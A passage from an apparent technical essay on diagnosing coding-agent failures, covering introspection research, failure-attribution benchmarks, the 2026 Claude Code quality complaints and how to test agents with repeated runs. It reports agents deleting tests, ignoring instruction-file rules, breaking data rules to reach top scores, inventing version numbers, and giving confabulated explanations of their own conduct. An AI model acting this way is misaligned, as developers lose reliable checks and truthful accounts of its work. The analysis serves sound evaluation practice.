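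The model was in the same state in every run before the final answer, so it can't have had 7 as its secret number in one run and 3 in another. Shkolnikov uses "deferred commitment" for the error of treating a later report as evidence of an earlier choice or reason. In the TypeScript case, the context window held the rules, the cast and a question about why the two didn't match. An apology quoting the rules is a natural continuation of that text, regardless of what produced the cast. The game doesn't prove that models can never report causes, though, because the cast, unlike the secret number, existed before the question, and something in the model's earlier computation produced it.

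Other experiments test whether a model can access that earlier computation. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested Claude models at Anthropic. In one test, Lindsey planted the out-of-place word "bread" in Claude Opus 4.1's reply and asked about it. Claude said the word was an accident. When Lindsey repeated the test after inserting the pattern of internal activity associated with "bread" at a point before the planted word, Claude said the word was intentional.

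So Claude's answer depended on its earlier internal state as well as the visible text, but it was false, because the experimenter had written the word. In a separate test, Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and correctly named an inserted concept about 20% of the time under the best settings, and Lindsey warns that the rest of what they said about it may have been invented. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the work on large open models. Those models often detected that something was wrong but couldn't identify it, and named common, concrete concepts instead. If coding agents are similar, an agent's report that something went wrong at a particular step deserves more trust than its explanation of why.

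The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that results were already mixed in 2025. Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and it did so more accurately than a second model trained on records of the first one's behaviour. But Song and colleagues found that models' judgements about whether a sentence was grammatical matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. The survey also describes experiments in which researchers put hints about the answer in a prompt. The models used the hints, but only a minority of their reasoning traces mentioned them. A README full of npm commands could similarly steer an agent towards `npm install` without appearing in its explanation.

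The most encouraging result is from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They had 18 models make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain them. A second model then predicted what the first would decide in a similar case, once without the explanation and once with it. They scored an explanation by how much of the possible improvement it delivered:

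gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, the gain is 10 ÷ 30, or 33%. Across 7,000 pairs of cases, the models' gains ranged from 11% to 37%, so the explanations carried information about how each model decides.

Mayne and colleagues then replaced each explanation with one from an outside model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations were better, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For Claude 4.5 models, the gain was 30.2% with their own explanations and 28.0% with outside models' explanations. Any competent model that saw the case and the answer could therefore have provided most of the useful content, which weakens the argument for asking the model that made the mistake.

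Between 5% and 15% of explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. GPT-5.2, for example, justified letting a car drive straight on with a principle of not taking active measures, but it had the car swerve when the researchers swapped the pedestrians' genders.

A good score on this test doesn't show where an explanation comes from. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) distinguishes self-reports that only match a model's behaviour from those that also share a cause with it. A developer can learn what went wrong inside the model only from the second kind. The decisions in Mayne and colleagues' study were also much simpler than the hundreds of steps in a coding session. I expect explanations to be worse in coding sessions, but these experiments don't measure that.

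### Finding the faulty step in a transcript

A different model can look for the cause by reading the transcript, but models did this poorly in early tests. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, introduced Who&When, a set of failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems, with human labels for the agent and the step responsible. The best method named the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time. Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *TRAIL*, had people annotate the errors in 148 long traces, and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11%.

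Scores have risen since. The table gives the top result for a general-purpose model in each of three 2026 studies.

| Test | Average length | Model and method | Exact step found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who&When, short runs | 9 steps | GPT-5.6 Terra, asked directly | 52.4% |
| Who&When, long runs | 29 steps | Claude Opus 4.8, asked directly | 39.3% |
| RootSE, coding | 52 steps | Gemini 3.1 Pro, using TrajAudit | 55.9% |
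| TRAVERSE, coding | 28 steps | Gemini 3.1 Pro, asked directly | 26.8% |
| TRAVERSE, terminal work | 33 steps | GPT-5.5, asked directly | 32.3% |

The Who&When scores come from *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The percentages are consistent with a test set of only 28 long runs, where 39.3% would be 11 correct answers, so the ranking of the models means little. Newer models asked directly do at least as well as the specialised method in *FALAT* (Rafi and Kim, June 2026), which reached 46.0% on short runs and 29.1% on long ones. Zheng and colleagues also found that a simple classifier reading the internal activity of Qwen 7B, a small open model, located the faulty step in 47.6% of short runs. The best prompt to the same model located it in only 14.3%, so a model's written answer can leave out information that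 the model has.

RootSE, from *TrajAudit* (Wang, Xie and Huo, 2026), is closest to a developer's situation. It contains 102 failures selected from 500 runs by coding agents, each with a clear task and exactly one failing test. Two annotators marked the earliest step where a different action would have led to success. For 30 of the runs, they replaced the marked step with a corrected one and let the agent continue. All 30 then succeeded, which is unusually good support for the labels.

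Claude Sonnet 4.5 found the marked step in 24.5% of runs when given the whole transcript. TrajAudit, a diagnostic system by Wang and colleagues, raised this to 52.0% with the same model. It gets a preliminary diagnosis from the failing test, hides tool output that contains neither code changes nor error words, and lets the model open the hidden parts as needed. The score fell by 17.7 points without the preliminary diagnosis and by 13.8 without the hiding. Developers can easily copy this by giving the model the failed check first and letting it search the log, instead of pasting in the whole transcript.

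TrajAudit stated the correct cause of the failure in 52.9% of runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini 3.1 Pro was better at finding the step but gave the correct cause in only 45.9%. When an agent breaks a rule, developers usually need the cause more than the step, because anyone can search a log for `npm install`. These failures were mostly faulty code rather than broken rules, so the figures apply only roughly here.

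Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, built TRAVERSE from 1,423 agent runs, with human labels for every step. Six leading models did badly at finding the first mistake, although the better ones came within three steps of it about half the time. A small model the researchers trained for the task did better than all six. The general models also misjudged whether a run contained a mistake at all. About two in five of the coding runs that GPT-5.5 flagged as failures were correct, and Claude Opus 4.6 missed roughly two-thirds of the real failures. A developer who asks an assistant what went wrong may therefore get an explanation for a mistake that never happened.

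In 38.5% of runs with a first mistake, the agent never noticed it. When nothing had visibly broken, the agent caught the mistake unaided in only about one run in seven. About 43% of failed runs had no single turning point because the failure built up gradually. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) cites other work that objects to labelling one faulty step for the same reason.

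Higher scores on some other benchmarks are less impressive than they look. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examined benchmarks in which researchers had planted many of the errors. On one, a word-counting classifier that saw a single turn at a time tied with GPT-4.1 at 50.3%. The classifier did well on planted errors, but on natural ones it scored 20.0%, compared with 54.5% for GPT-4.1. On another, models trained on the benchmark's labels scored at least 99.7%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 points when Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the error. RootSE and TRAVERSE use failures that agents produced themselves, so their lower scores are a better guide. Stronger models have come out since these tests, so a developer today can probably expect somewhat better results.

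Broken rules do have one advantage over faulty code, which is that the standard already exists in writing. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes AgentRx, a system that has a model write down constraints that a correct run should satisfy, checks every step against them, and passes the results to a judging model. An instruction file already contains many such constraints. (*Wink* (2026) describes a system that looks for misbehaviour while the agent is still working and offers it guidance.)

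### From an explanation to a test

Vincent's question paid off because the answer suggested an edit. A developer can get the same benefit without having to believe the answer, by treating it as a list of things to try:

1. Save the session log, the instruction file and the model and harness versions, and note the state of the code before the failure.
2. Give a fresh session or a different model the log and the files, and describe the work as another agent's. Ask for several possible causes, each with an exact quotation from the files or the log, and allow "unknown" as an answer.
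3. Check the quotations. Drop any cause that depends on text that doesn't exist or that the agent hadn't received when it acted.
4. For each remaining cause, write down what should happen if it is right. Change that one thing and rerun the same task from the same starting code, with and without the change.

Researchers also use the last step to check diagnoses. According to *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026), the systems DoVer and AgentDebug change the step suspected of causing the failure and run the agent again. *CARE* (2026), which concerns customer-service agents, replays failures where feasible, varying the model, the written instructions, and the tools or harness independently. If that doesn't isolate a cause, it records several causes or none. It also warns that a recent change to the instructions isn't to blame merely because it came just before the failure.

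For the deleted tests, the developer would need a disposable copy of the project with a test that is hard to fix, and four versions of CLAUDE.md: the original, one without the two suspect statements, one with the new line about coverage, and one with both changes. If the two statements caused the deletions, removing them should reduce deletions even without the new line. If only the new line helps, the diagnosis from the four sessions was wrong, although the remedy it led to works.

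One run of each version isn't enough. If Claude deletes tests in one run out of five, a single run has an 80% chance of going well even if the edit did nothing. Wang and colleagues put the average cost of rerunning a coding agent on a benchmark task at nearly a dollar, so ten runs of each version would cost about $40.

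## Session logs and the Claude Code complaints of early 2026

A developer who suspects that an agent behaved better two months ago needs records from that time, because rerunning a task only shows what the agent does now. The harness often keeps such records. Claude Code, for example, saves session logs on the developer's machine, and a program can count the files opened and commands run across thousands of sessions.

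The best-known attempt to do this began in early April 2026, when Stella Laurenzo, AMD's senior director of AI according to PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'*, opened an issue (a public bug report) on Claude Code's GitHub page. Laurenzo wrote that Claude had "regressed to the point it cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering". Users on several forums had been trading anecdotes and benchmarks for weeks to work out what had changed, according to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026).

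Agent Hypervisor's *Thinking Depth Regression* credits the data analysis in Laurenzo's issue to Ben Vanik, who published it in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026). Vanik used Claude Opus 4.6 to analyze 6,852 session files from four projects, covering 30 January to 1 April. The files contained 234,760 tool calls and 17,871 blocks of thinking, the text in which the model reasons before it answers or acts. The work was systems programming, such as compilers and graphics drivers.

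Claude also wrote the text, which attributes the decline to shallower thinking. Anyone with the log files could redo the counts, but the explanation is closer to a self-report. Claude added, "I cannot tell from the inside whether I am thinking deeply or not."

### What Vanik counted

The main measure is reads per edit, the number of times the agent opened a file divided by the number of times it edited one, so 33 reads and five edits give 6.6. An edit counts as made without a prior read if the file isn't among the agent's recent reads, though Vanik doesn't define "recent". A user interrupt is the user pressing Escape to stop the agent. Self-corrections are phrases such as "oh wait" and "no wait" in the agent's output.

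| | 30 Jan–12 Feb | 13 Feb–7 Mar | 8–23 Mar | 24 Mar–1 Apr |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reads per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 | – |
| Edits without a prior read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% | – |
| Whole-file rewrites, as a share of changes | 4.9% | – | 10.0% | 11.1% |
| User interrupts per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 | 11.4 |
| Self-corrections per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 | 26.6 |
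| Tool calls, approximate | 16,000 | 109,000 | 97,000 | 13,000 |

The last row isn't in Vanik's analysis, but it follows from his counts and percentages. The broader ratio of all research to all file changes fell from 8.7 to 2.8, so the agent hadn't simply switched from opening files to searching them.

Thinking was harder to measure, because Claude Code stopped showing it in the logs between 5 and 12 March. Each thinking block still had a signature, a long string of characters. McCanna explains in *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic* that this string contains the model's reasoning, encrypted with a key that only Anthropic has. But longer reasoning produces a longer signature. Vanik compared the lengths of the signature and the readable text in 7,146 blocks that had both, and found a correlation of 0.971, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.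 His figures give about one character of thinking for every 2.65 characters of signature, so a hidden block with a 1,560-character signature counts as 589 characters of thinking.

On this estimate, the median block had about 2,200 characters up to 8 February, 720 in late February, 560 in the first days of March and 600 after 12 March. The conversion could be wrong for the hidden blocks if Anthropic changed the signature format when it hid the text. That wouldn't affect the drop in February, when the text was still visible.

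A bigger problem is that the median block length doesn't measure how much a model thinks per task. If a model thinks more often but in shorter stretches, the median falls even if the total amount of thinking doesn't. A turn with no thinking also presumably leaves no block, so the median omits the turns a developer would worry about most.

Vanik also wrote a hook that runs when the agent tries to end its turn. It searches the agent's last message for phrases such as "should I continue", "good stopping point" and "not caused by my changes", and if it finds one, it sends the agent an instruction to keep working. Vanik reports 173 hits in the 17 days after 8 March and none before. His breakdown by category adds up to 149 and his breakdown by date to 176, so the total is approximate.

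### The drift from CLAUDE.md

These projects had a CLAUDE.md of more than 5,000 words, about six times the median that Zarzycki found in open-source projects. It covered naming, clean-up code, the layout of data structures, comments and error handling. According to Vanik, Claude followed these conventions reliably at first and later broke several of them:

- It used abbreviated variable names such as `buf`, `len` and `cnt`, which the file ruled out.
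- It departed from the required pattern for clean-up code.
- It left comments about code it had removed.
- It wrote phrases such as "Phase 2" and "will be completed later" in the code, despite an explicit ban.

Vanik gives no counts for any of this, although it is the part of the analysis most relevant to instruction files. A script could have measured compliance by calculating the share of new variables named `buf` in each period. Without that measurement, it isn't clear whether Claude broke the naming rule twice as often in March or ten times as often, or whether Vanik was reading the code more closely by then.

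Claude's explanation was that the rules were in its context window but it no longer had enough thinking to check each edit against them. This is plausible, but an overlong rules file or compaction in long sessions could cause the same violations. Nobody tested the explanation by varying the amount of thinking while keeping the file the same.

### What else changed between the two periods

The fall from 6.6 reads per edit to 2.0 is too large to dismiss as noise, but it could reflect a change in the agent or in the work. The percentages imply about 1,160 edits in the 14-day good period and 14,900 in the 16 days from 8 to 23 March. Vanik ran one to three sessions at a time in February. In early March he moved to five to ten or more, across ten projects, with agents starting other agents. He attributes part of the rise in usage to this change.

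A change in the kind of work could lower reads per edit on its own. In a hypothetical example, an agent always reads eight files per edit when debugging and two when writing new code. If debugging falls from 80% of edits in February to 10% in March, the overall figure drops from 6.8 to 2.6, even though the agent hasn't changed. Differences in the work also affect real comparisons. *Practice split is size confounded* (sg4tech, 2026) compared 88 Claude Code threads with and without a code review. Those with a review used about 20 times as many tokens, almost entirely because developers ask for reviews on big jobs.

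Vanik could have checked by comparing similar tasks within one project and separating the main agents from the subagents, but he did neither in the published analysis.

The baseline also rests on little data. Vanik's January logs were mostly gone because Claude Code deletes old logs by default. He gave the limit as 20 days and advised others to set `cleanupPeriodDays` to 365. The surviving logs from the period he calls good start on 30 January and account for only about 7% of the tool calls. They contain roughly 15 interrupts, at a rate of 0.9 per 1,000 calls. The agent made 21.8 reads per edit in the first partial week and 6.3 in the next, so the steepest fall happened within the good period.

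Some February records seem to be missing too. Vanik counts 1,498 requests to the model in February and 119,341 in March, an 80-fold rise, and attributes much of it to degraded agents repeating failed work. But about 16,000 tool calls had already happened by 12 February, more than ten for every request recorded in January and February combined. In March there were fewer than two per request. The 80-fold figure is probably an artefact of incomplete logs, and the same error affects his estimates of wasted computing.

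Interrupts and stop-hook hits are also flawed measures. People interrupt more when they watch more closely, and Vanik went from leaving agents alone for half an hour to supervising single sessions. He wrote the hook in response to failures, adding each phrase after a particular incident, so a count of zero for an earlier period may only mean that the hook wasn't running yet. For a fair comparison, he would have to run the same list of phrases over the February messages, and he doesn't mention doing so. Even then, the list would be biased towards the agent's wording in March. It would also count true statements, since a failing test sometimes does predate the agent's changes.

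Vanik's other measures come from his own prompts. The share with signs of frustration rose from 5.8% to 9.8%, and he used "please" about half as often. This is good evidence that he was unhappier with the tool, but weak evidence about the reason, because by 8 March he already believed that quality had dropped. Logs can also show one agent's instructions to another as if a person had typed them, as METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) points out. METR checked 100 messages from its most advanced user and found no obvious mistakes of this kind.

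### Cherny's reply

Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, responded on GitHub and Hacker News (as bcherny). He wrote that the setting that hid the thinking was "a UI-only change" that made responses faster by skipping summaries of the thinking, and that it did not affect the thinking itself. Users could restore the summaries with `showThinkingSummaries: true`. He suggested that Claude had found no thinking in the logs and might not have detected that it was still happening.

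This answers the analysis's main claim, that the decline matched the disappearance of the thinking. It doesn't answer the rest of the analysis, because Vanik had used signatures to account for hidden thinking, and his estimate had already fallen by two-thirds while the thinking text was still visible.

Cherny offered two other changes as explanations for that earlier fall. On 9 February, with the launch of Opus 4.6, Claude Code switched to adaptive thinking, in which the model adjusts how long it thinks on each turn instead of having a fixed budget. On 3 March (4 March in Anthropic's later account), the default reasoning effort became medium. Only the first change came early enough to explain a decline in February. Cherny said Anthropic had evaluated both changes carefully. He advised users who wanted more thinking to choose high effort, and closed the issue as completed.

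Some replies supported him. One user, who hadn't known about the new default until the output "nosedived", lost about a day of work but had no terrible sessions after setting effort to max. Another, who used high effort for almost everything, had found Opus 4.6 a huge improvement. But others said Claude had rushed to finish even though they had been on high effort all along.

Vanik, posting as "noxa" under Cherny's reply, wrote that he got his results with effort at max, adaptive thinking off and a high limit on thinking tokens. He didn't say when he chose those settings. If they were in place from early February, neither of Cherny's changes explains his data. If he chose them in March, after the problems began, adaptive thinking could still account for the February decline.

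Vanik's theory was that Anthropic had begun to ration thinking for subscribers according to load, cutting it to about a tenth of its former depth, though his estimate was 27% of the baseline. He also tested the load theory by time of day. After 8 March, thinking blocks outside working hours were 17.7% shorter than those within them, which went against the theory. Claude then found support for it in the hourly figures, but one of the best hours had only 13 blocks.

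A user called JamesSwift, who was using high effort, submitted five session identifiers, and Cherny read the transcripts alongside Anthropic's own records. They confirmed that every request had used high effort. Claude had done no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, such as a version number and part of a commit identifier, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. Cherny now suspected that adaptive thinking allotted too little reasoning to some turns, and suggested turning it off with `CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_ADAPTIVE_THINKING=1`.

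This is better evidence than the signatures, because Cherny could see whether the model had reasoned. But it comes from sessions that one user picked because they had gone badly. Cherny didn't say how many turns without reasoning had gone well. If most of them had, the missing reasoning explains less than it seems to. One user said the workaround made a huge difference, but JamesSwift sent three more bad sessions and concluded that it wasn't the answer. Several people asked why the issue remained closed if the model team was now investigating. Fortune (2026) later reported that users felt "gaslit" by the company's response.

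### What Anthropic found

On 23 April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes to the product around the model. Anthropic said that it never intentionally degrades its models and that the API was unaffected.

Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort from high to medium on 4 March and reversed the change on 7 April. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the interface seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly lower intelligence with much less delay on most tasks. Anthropic told users about the change in a dialog and later added reminders of the setting, but most users stayed on medium. Anthropic now calls the change the wrong trade-off. By 23 April, the default was "xhigh" for the newly released Opus 4.7 and high for other models.

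**Lost reasoning, 26 March to 10 April.** Claude normally keeps its earlier reasoning in the conversation, so that on later turns it has a record of why it made an edit. Anthropic wanted to clear old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, because resuming such a session is slow and expensive. A bug made Claude Code clear it again on every following turn. Suppose a developer asks for a refactoring, goes to lunch and comes back:

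1. On the first message after lunch, Claude Code discards all but the latest block of reasoning, as intended.
2. On the next message, it discards the reasoning from the turn before.
3. If the developer sends a message while Claude is in the middle of using tools, Claude loses even its reasoning from the current job.

The agent kept editing with less and less record of why it had started. Users saw it forget things, repeat itself and make odd choices of tools. Each deletion from that record also stopped Anthropic's servers from reusing earlier computation, and Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits faster than expected.

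From 16 to 20 April, the system prompt limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 unless the task needed more. Anthropic added these limits because Opus 4.7 tended to be wordy. It later removed lines from the prompt one at a time to measure each line's effect on a broader set of tests, and one test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and 4.7. The 3% is hard to judge because Anthropic doesn't give the number of tests or runs, though a drop in both models is less likely to be a fluke than a drop in one.

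Anthropic's tests showed a small loss from the first change, which Anthropic judged worth accepting. The word limits passed several weeks of testing because the tests covered too narrow a set of tasks. The bug passed human and automated code review, several kinds of automated test and everyday use by staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments obscured it. One ran only inside Anthropic, and the other changed how Claude Code displayed thinking and suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

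Some people normally work by returning to idle sessions, which Anthropic describes as a corner case. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, counted 11 such sessions open at the time and estimated that he spends more time prompting in them than in recent ones.

Anthropic also reran its automated code reviewer on the changes that had introduced the bug. With access to all the relevant repositories, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not. The test covered only one bug, which the testers already knew about, and Anthropic doesn't report how many false alarms either model raised. Anthropic responded by letting the reviewer see additional repositories.

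### The two timelines

| Date | In Vanik's logs | At Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 Jan–8 Feb | About 2,200 characters per thinking block; reads per edit fall from 21.8 to 6.3 | – |
| 9 Feb | 5.2 reads per edit that week | Adaptive thinking becomes the default with Opus 4.6 |
| 16 Feb–1 Mar | About 720 characters; 2.8 and then 3.2 reads per edit | – |
| 4 Mar | About 560 characters; 2.5 reads per edit that week | Default effort drops to medium |
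| 5–12 Mar | Thinking text disappears from the logs | Interface change, according to Cherny |
| 16–22 Mar | 1.7 reads per edit; 43 stop-hook hits on 18 March | – |
| 26 Mar | 2.0 reads per edit that week, then 1.6 | Reasoning bug begins |
| 1 Apr | Logs end | – |
| 7–10 Apr | – | Anthropic restores high effort and fixes the bug |
| 16–20 Apr | – | Word limits in force |

The word limits came two weeks after Vanik's last log, and the reasoning bug overlaps with only the final seven days of his logs. The remaining cause is the change to the default effort level on 4 March, but the logs show no sudden shift then. Estimated thinking was 560 characters around that date and 600 later in the month, as would be expected if Vanik had set his own effort level, as he said. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) acknowledges that the postmortem doesn't verify every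 claim in the analysis, but says the symptoms align closely with the three causes. The symptoms do resemble the causes, but the dates mostly don't match.

Anthropic confirmed that Claude Code had got worse for many users in March and April, and that its own changes were responsible. People who had complained of forgetfulness, or of a less intelligent agent on default settings, were right. Anthropic denied that it had degraded the models on purpose or that hiding the thinking had reduced it. Outsiders cannot verify much of this because their logs contain only encrypted reasoning. Suspicions of rationing persisted into May, when Orosz (2026), in *Did capacity shortages turn Anthropic hostile to devs?*, asked whether a shortage of computing capacity explained the company's treatment of developers.

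The February decline remains unexplained. The switch to adaptive thinking fits the dates best. The 2,200-character baseline ends on 8 February, the day before the switch, and Cherny found turns without reasoning in a later set of sessions, but the postmortem doesn't mention adaptive thinking. The new model could also behave differently from its predecessor whatever its thinking settings, and Vanik's figures aren't split by model. His growing and changing workload could account for some or all of the fall in reads per edit, though it explains shorter thinking less naturally. I lean towards adaptive thinking and the new model as part of the cause, with the change in workload exaggerating the tool-use figures, but these logs can't separate these effects.

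The three causes also don't explain the start of the trouble in JamesSwift's sessions, which he dated to about 20 March. He was on high effort, and the reasoning bug came later. Anthropic has the records to investigate both cases. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) draws on about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, but it studies what people do with the agent and how their expertise matters.

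InfoQ cites a Reddit user who reported that instructions to be brief were still in the system prompt after Anthropic said it had removed the limits. The user's workaround, a hook that ran before edits, seemed to help, and InfoQ takes that as validation of Anthropic's diagnosis. This is weak evidence because the hook countered five different behaviors at once and the improvement is one person's impression.

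### The two investigations of 2025

Both Anthropic and OpenAI had been through something similar the year before. Users began reporting worse answers from Claude in August 2025, and on 12 September Anthropic announced in its public incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had identified the causes. There were again three, but they were in the infrastructure that runs the models. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* lists them as requests sent to the wrong servers, output with odd characters or broken code, and a fault that selected lower-quality responses too often. InfoQ (2025) adds that heavy demand caused none of them. Willison's *A postmortem of three recent issues* quotes Anthropic's statement at the time that it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load.

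Which test can find a fault depends on where the fault is. In April 2026, a developer could in principle have sent the same task to the model through the API, without Claude Code, and seen the problem disappear. In September 2025, the same test could have misled them, because the faults were on the servers and could affect requests from any harness.

OpenAI's investigation was less conclusive. Complaints about Codex grew after the GPT-5-Codex model launched on 15 September 2025, but they were hard to interpret. In the forum thread *Codex is rapidly degrading*, for example, some people reported that the model had got worse, while others reported that their editor had frozen. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how a group of engineers spent a week proposing causes and testing them one by one. OpenAI moved all its staff to the same set-up as customers, removed more than 60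 internal feature switches, and changed the feedback command so that engineers could trace a bad conversation to the exact hardware it had run on.

They found no single large fault, but several small ones:

- Some older hardware performed slightly worse, so OpenAI withdrew it.
- Results got worse with each compaction in a session, and more sessions were using compaction.
- When an edit failed, the model sometimes deleted the file and created it again, which could go wrong if something interrupted it.
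- A bug in how the system chose tokens made the model switch languages in the middle of an answer. It affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

They also found no decline in tests of every Codex CLI version from 0.40 onwards or in tests of two months of prompt changes. Two extra line breaks around the tool descriptions were harmless. Users' set-ups, however, had become more complex, with more external tools attached. The Codex team recommends minimal set-ups and short conversations, and the trend suggests that some of the decline came from how people were using the agent. Vanik's expansion in March raises the same possibility for his data.

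A week of tests missed a separate Codex fault. *Ghost in the Codex Machine* (Fitch, 2026) traces it to a security step that ran when the program started. OpenAI had shipped that step on 1 October 2025, a month before it published its findings. Fitch reported the fault on 8 January 2026, with a reproduction and benchmarks, and a fix followed the next day.

Specific cases were more useful than overall statistics for locating faults. Anthropic credits its 2026 diagnosis to users who sent feedback from within Claude Code or posted reproducible examples. Vanik used 234,760 tool calls to show that something had changed in his sessions. With five identifiers from JamesSwift, an engineer took less than a day to find particular turns with no reasoning.

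### Taking these measures from one's own logs

A developer with a few months of logs can do better than Vanik in one respect, by directly measuring how often the agent follows a rule. Reads per edit is only a proxy, because an agent can read carefully and still break the pnpm rule by running `npm install`. To check that rule, a script could find every command that changes a dependency and record whether it used pnpm. If an agent made 50 such changes in February and used pnpm for 45, its compliance rate was 90%.

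The count has to use the same unit in both periods. The definitions in SyFI TraceLab, a public collection of 665,453 steps from Claude and Codex logs, suit most purposes. A session is one continuous trace of work, a request runs from one user input to the agent's final response, and a step is a single call to the model. In Vanik's case, interrupts per request would have been more informative than interrupts per tool call, because the number of tool calls per request may have changed.

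Ideally, the developer writes the script before looking at the results, runs it over both periods, and compares only similar work, meaning the same project and the same kind of task, with main agents and subagents compared separately. The developer should also keep a dated record of the effort setting with the saved logs and version numbers because, as Vanik's case shows, a lot can depend on one missing date. Even a careful count can't rule out that the tasks changed, which is the reason to run a fixed task enough times to tell a decline from chance.

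## Repeating a fixed task to tell a real change from chance

A coding agent often produces different results when given the same task twice, so one bad session is weak evidence that the agent has changed. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this variation on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues with automated tests for the fixes. They ran each combination of three models, two harnesses and two randomness settings ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. Depending on the combination, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, even though nothing had changed between runs.

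An average over 500 tasks doesn't show how much results vary between attempts at the same task. In one harness, the model DeepSWE-preview solved an average of 34.4% of tasks per attempt. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9% of tasks at least once and 15.5% every time, so on about 37% of tasks it succeeded in some attempts and failed in others.

Models normally choose each token partly at random. Turning that randomness off didn't stop the variation, because rounding and the way servers group requests can still change which token the model picks when two are almost equally likely. In one such pair of runs, the model's text was identical for 93 tokens before one run continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". The first run looked in a single file and put new code in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole folder and solved the task.

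These were fairly weak models by current standards, but newer ones vary too. *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark of web programming, repeated its whole evaluation three times. Claude Fable 5's overall grade had a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 0.004, compared with about 0.025 for Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6. Because the variation differs between models, a developer can't use one model's margin of error for another.

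Running each option three times doesn't reliably show which is better. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) gave agents a single task, improving a program that predicts late flights, and ran each of six harness-model pairings 52 times. When they compared two harnesses on the same model using three runs of each, the weaker harness came out ahead 28–44% of the time.

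### Setting up the comparison

Suppose a developer suspects that a Claude Code update has made the agent ignore the pnpm rule. A fair test looks like this:

1. Choose a commit (a saved state of the code) and start every run from a fresh copy of it. The task must require a new dependency, or the rule never applies.
2. Write the prompt once and reuse it word for word.
3. Pin the model by its full version name, and record the reasoning effort. Pin the harness too, with automatic updates off.
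4. Open a new session for each run. Clear Claude Code's auto memory as well, or a correction from one run could affect the next.
5. Change one thing, in this case the harness version.
6. Alternate between the old and new versions instead of running them in two blocks.
7. Check the commands and the resulting files with a script.

For the last step, Plannotator's *Why AI Agents Ignore Instructions and How to Test Them* recommends writing down what must happen, what must not happen, the expected final state, and the evidence for each. Here, the new package must appear in pnpm's lockfile, `package-lock.json` must not exist, and the session log must contain no `npm install`. Checking the log is necessary because an agent could run npm and then delete `package-lock.json`. Plannotator also treats finishing the task and following the instructions as separate results.

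The flight experiment shows why they should be separate. In 10 of the 312 runs, including the seven with the highest scores, the agent broke the rules about which data it could use. Anyone choosing the best run by score alone would have chosen one that broke the rules. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found the violations by running automatic checks on every delivered program and then reading each one the checks flagged. They cleared seven of the flagged programs, so a developer should read the failures a script reports before counting them.

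### How many runs are enough

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka use a standard approximation for the number of runs:

runs of each version ≈ 16 × variance ÷ gap²

Running each version 16 × variance ÷ gap² times, where the gap is the size of the change to be detected, gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change of that size (80% power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. For a yes-or-no result that comes out "yes" with probability p, the variance is p × (1 − p). If success falls from 60% to 50%, the variances are 0.24 and 0.25, which average 0.245. The gap is 0.1, so each version needs 16 × 0.245 ÷ 0.01, or about 390 runs.

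| Change in rate | Runs of each version |
| --- | --- |
| 60% to 55% | 1,560 |
| 60% to 50% | 392 |
| 60% to 40% | 96 |
| 95% to 50% | 12 |

The last row covers a rule that the agent used to follow nearly always and now follows half the time. The approximation gives 12 runs, but it underestimates the number needed when samples are this small. A common correction raises it to 19, so 20 is sensible. At roughly a dollar a run, the cost Wang and colleagues reported for benchmark tasks, two sets of 20 runs cost about $40. Detecting the fall from 60% to 50% would cost nearly $800.

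Checking whether the agent follows the rule therefore takes far fewer runs than checking overall success, provided compliance has dropped sharply. It is also more direct, because an agent that installs with npm in half its runs may still deliver a working calendar widget every time, leaving the success rate unchanged.

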